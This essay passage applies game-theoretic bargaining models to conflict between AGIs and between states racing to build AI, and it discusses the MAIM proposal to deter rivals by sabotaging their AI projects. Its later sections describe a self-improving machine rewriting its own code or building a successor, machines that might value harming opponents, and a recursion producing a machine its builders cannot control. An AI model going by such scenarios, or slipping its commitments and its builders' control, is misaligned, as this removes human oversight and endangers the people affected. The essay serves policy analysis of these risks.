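War can also break out when both sides agree about their relative strength. Suppose A's chance of winning is still 0.6, but A doesn't know how much B minds fighting. A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B would count the harm of war as 0.3, and a 40 per cent chance that B would count it as only 0.1. A could safely demand 0.7. If A demands 0.9, B will give way if the figure is 0.3 and fight if it is 0.1. War gives A 0.5 on average, so A's average result from demanding 0.9 is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. The larger demand is therefore better for A despite the 40 per cent risk of war. Asking B wouldn't help, because B would say the harm was low either way.

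### Would more intelligence keep the peace?

There is a good case that superhuman machines would fight each other less than people do. They would misjudge the odds less often, and might be able to share information in ways people can't. For instance, both sides could inspect a program that took in their secret plans, calculated the probability of victory and revealed only that number. If they could read each other's code, they might also make commitments that depend on what the other's code says, as in program equilibrium.

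Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) argue in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that highly capable machines might not avoid costly conflicts, meaning those where some other outcome would have been better for every agent involved. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with broad abilities at least comparable to a person's.) The machines might still have private information, or they might be unable to commit to a deal. A conflict that people would find terrible also might not be costly to the machines, for example because they liked fighting.

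Private information would be a problem even for perfect reasoners. The shared program gives the right answer only if both sides enter their real plans, and a side that is weaker than it looks has reason to exaggerate. In the example where A demands 0.9, A calculates everything correctly and still runs a 40 per cent risk of war. Making A cleverer would change this only if it let A discover how much a war would harm B, or gave B a way to prove it.

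Commitment is a problem because a deal may benefit both sides today and still give one of them a reason to break it later. A large advantage from striking first creates this problem immediately. Suppose whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.65, and each side again loses 0.1 by fighting. Each side can expect 0.55 from attacking first, so each needs at least 0.55 of the prize to stay peaceful, and no division gives both that much. Repeated dealings don't help if the loser won't survive to retaliate. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages had often been this large, even in 1914, and thought they more often made other disputes harder to settle. Machines that could disable an enemy within minutes might make such large advantages more common.

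A growing gap in power can have the same effect. Suppose the prize pays 1 a year for ten years, and a war would cost each side 1 in total. This year A and B are evenly matched, so fighting now is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to each. From next year A would win with probability 0.9. B would then expect to lose by fighting (0.1 × 9 − 1 = −0.1), so A could demand everything. The most A can give B before then is this year's 1, which is less than 4, so B attacks now. An equal split for all ten years would have given each side 5, but A would have no reason to keep a promise to split equally once it was stronger. If A's chance of winning were going to rise only to 0.55, A could give B this year's 1, and B could count on 0.45 × 9 − 1 = 3.05 later. The total of 4.05 is slightly more than B would get by fighting now, so B would not attack.

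As Fearon pointed out, B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects A to attack. Neither side has misjudged the other, so better reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem. Powell (2006) likewise found that large, rapid shifts in power could cause bargaining to break down, and a machine that was quickly improving itself would be an extreme case of this problem. The remedy would have to limit A's future power or bind its future choices. A might share its new technology with B or accept a limit on its computing power that B could check. A promise in A's code would be enough only if A couldn't later rewrite the code or build a successor without it.

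Not knowing what a machine wants matters most when it might have a taste for conflict. Bargaining can still work with a machine that doesn't mind losses, but it may fail with one that also values harming its opponent. Suppose, in the original example, that A doesn't mind its losses. Fighting is then worth 0.6 to A, which leaves a narrower range of deals, from 0.6 to 0.7. If A also values harming B at 0.2, fighting is worth 0.8 to A, which is more than B would give up.

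An unusual aim can make bargaining difficult even without spite. A machine might need 80 per cent of a country's electricity to complete a calculation and have no use for less, while its rival would rather fight than give up more than 70 per cent. They could draw lots that gave the machine all the electricity with probability 0.6, and both would do better on average than by fighting. Fearon reports that Mafia families apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But a machine that lost the draw would get nothing unless it then went to war, so it would need a way to commit itself to the result beforehand.

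### When nobody knows whose machine is better

Governments will probably face these problems before machines do, because they are already competing to build better AI. Payne warned in his 2018 article that uncertainty before a war about whose AI is best could be destabilising. Crude nuclear weapons like North Korea's can deter a much more advanced enemy, but he expected a slightly better military AI to defeat its rival comprehensively. A government could therefore know how many drones its rival has without knowing who would win.

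Fearon's argument shows that uncertainty alone isn't enough to cause a war. If both governments think they are equally likely to have the better machine, they agree that each has an even chance of winning. If war would cost each of them 0.1 of what is in dispute, both then prefer any split that gives each between 0.4 and 0.6 to fighting. The danger arises when each has private reasons to think its own machine is better. If each puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, each demands at least 0.6, so no split satisfies both.

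Rival governments could test their machines against each other to find out whose was better, but each would be reluctant to let the other study its best system and perhaps find weaknesses in it, as attackers did with the Go program KataGo. A public test might therefore help the loser catch up.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that states manage this competition through "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, by methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none should make the attempt.

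MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) is named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but it works differently. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM involves sabotaging a rival's AI project before it succeeds, which is closer to what Schelling called brute force. Sabotage depends less on knowing what the rival values, but the threat of it deters a rival only if the rival thinks the project is no longer worth pursuing.

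The proposal assumes that states can see enough of each other's projects to know when to act, and that they can act effectively. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend both assumptions in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that advanced AI needs data centres so large and hot that they are hard to hide underground, that most companies' security is lax, and that the supply of the best chips is easy to interrupt. Fixing all this would take time and effort that a state in a race can't easily spare. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement and might quickly produce a superintelligence.

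Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that any state would gain a decisive lead, because they think the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. The proposal can make sense even if they aren't certain of this, because a government may act on a serious possibility. But the more doubtful such a lead seems, the harder it is for a government to justify bombing a foreign data centre to prevent it.

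Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND raise a more damaging objection, and David Abecassis makes a similar one. They argue that a state threatened with sabotage might as well carry on, because abandoning the project also means losing it. Suppose completing the project is worth 100, carrying on costs another 20, and sabotage would work 70 per cent of the time. Carrying on is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10, compared with 0 for giving up. Sabotage alone would deter this state only if it worked more than 80 per cent of the time.

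Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even if the rival carries on, because the rival must spend resources protecting its project. But that protection may be worthwhile for the rival. If it raises the remaining cost to 40 and cuts the chance of successful sabotage to 30 per cent, carrying on is worth 0.7 × 100 − 40 = 30. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that protected its project in this way and refused to negotiate would reveal its hostile intentions, so others could justifiably consider stronger measures. They doubt that any state would carry on if it expected this response. That may be right, but then the state is deterred largely by the prospect of a wider conflict.

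Other critics worry about what states can observe. Rehman and colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, and Jason Ross Arnold warns that AI progress is hard to see and can be sudden. States can find a data centre by satellite, but they can't easily tell whether its chips are answering customers' questions or designing the next system. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has begun a recursion. If spies detect a real recursion 90 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is none, slightly more than half of all alarms will be false.

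Hendrycks and Khoja think these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They are right that frightened states might attack each other anyway, but MAIM relies on states acting on this intelligence, so its accuracy still matters. Their better reply is that MAIM includes an escalation ladder. A state responds to a doubtful alarm with a small disruption and keeps severe measures for clearer cases. They also want states to discuss which activities they won't tolerate and to let inspectors into data centres. Inspections could also help with the commitment problem, because a rising state could show that it was keeping within an agreed limit.

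Even accurate intelligence might come too late to act on. Abecassis argues that a recursion could produce a superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years, and that inspections would let states draw the line at an earlier stage. In 2026 no company had handed AI research over to machines entirely, so this was still a disagreement about forecasts.

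MAIM is meant to deter governments, whose wants are fairly well understood, not the machines they build. It therefore avoids much of the difficulty of threatening a mind with unknown aims, as long as the government can still stop its own project. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that a recursion could produce a machine its builders can't control. Threatening the government would then be useless, because it could no longer comply. Other states would have to fall back on sabotage, which would work only if they could reach every copy of the machine.
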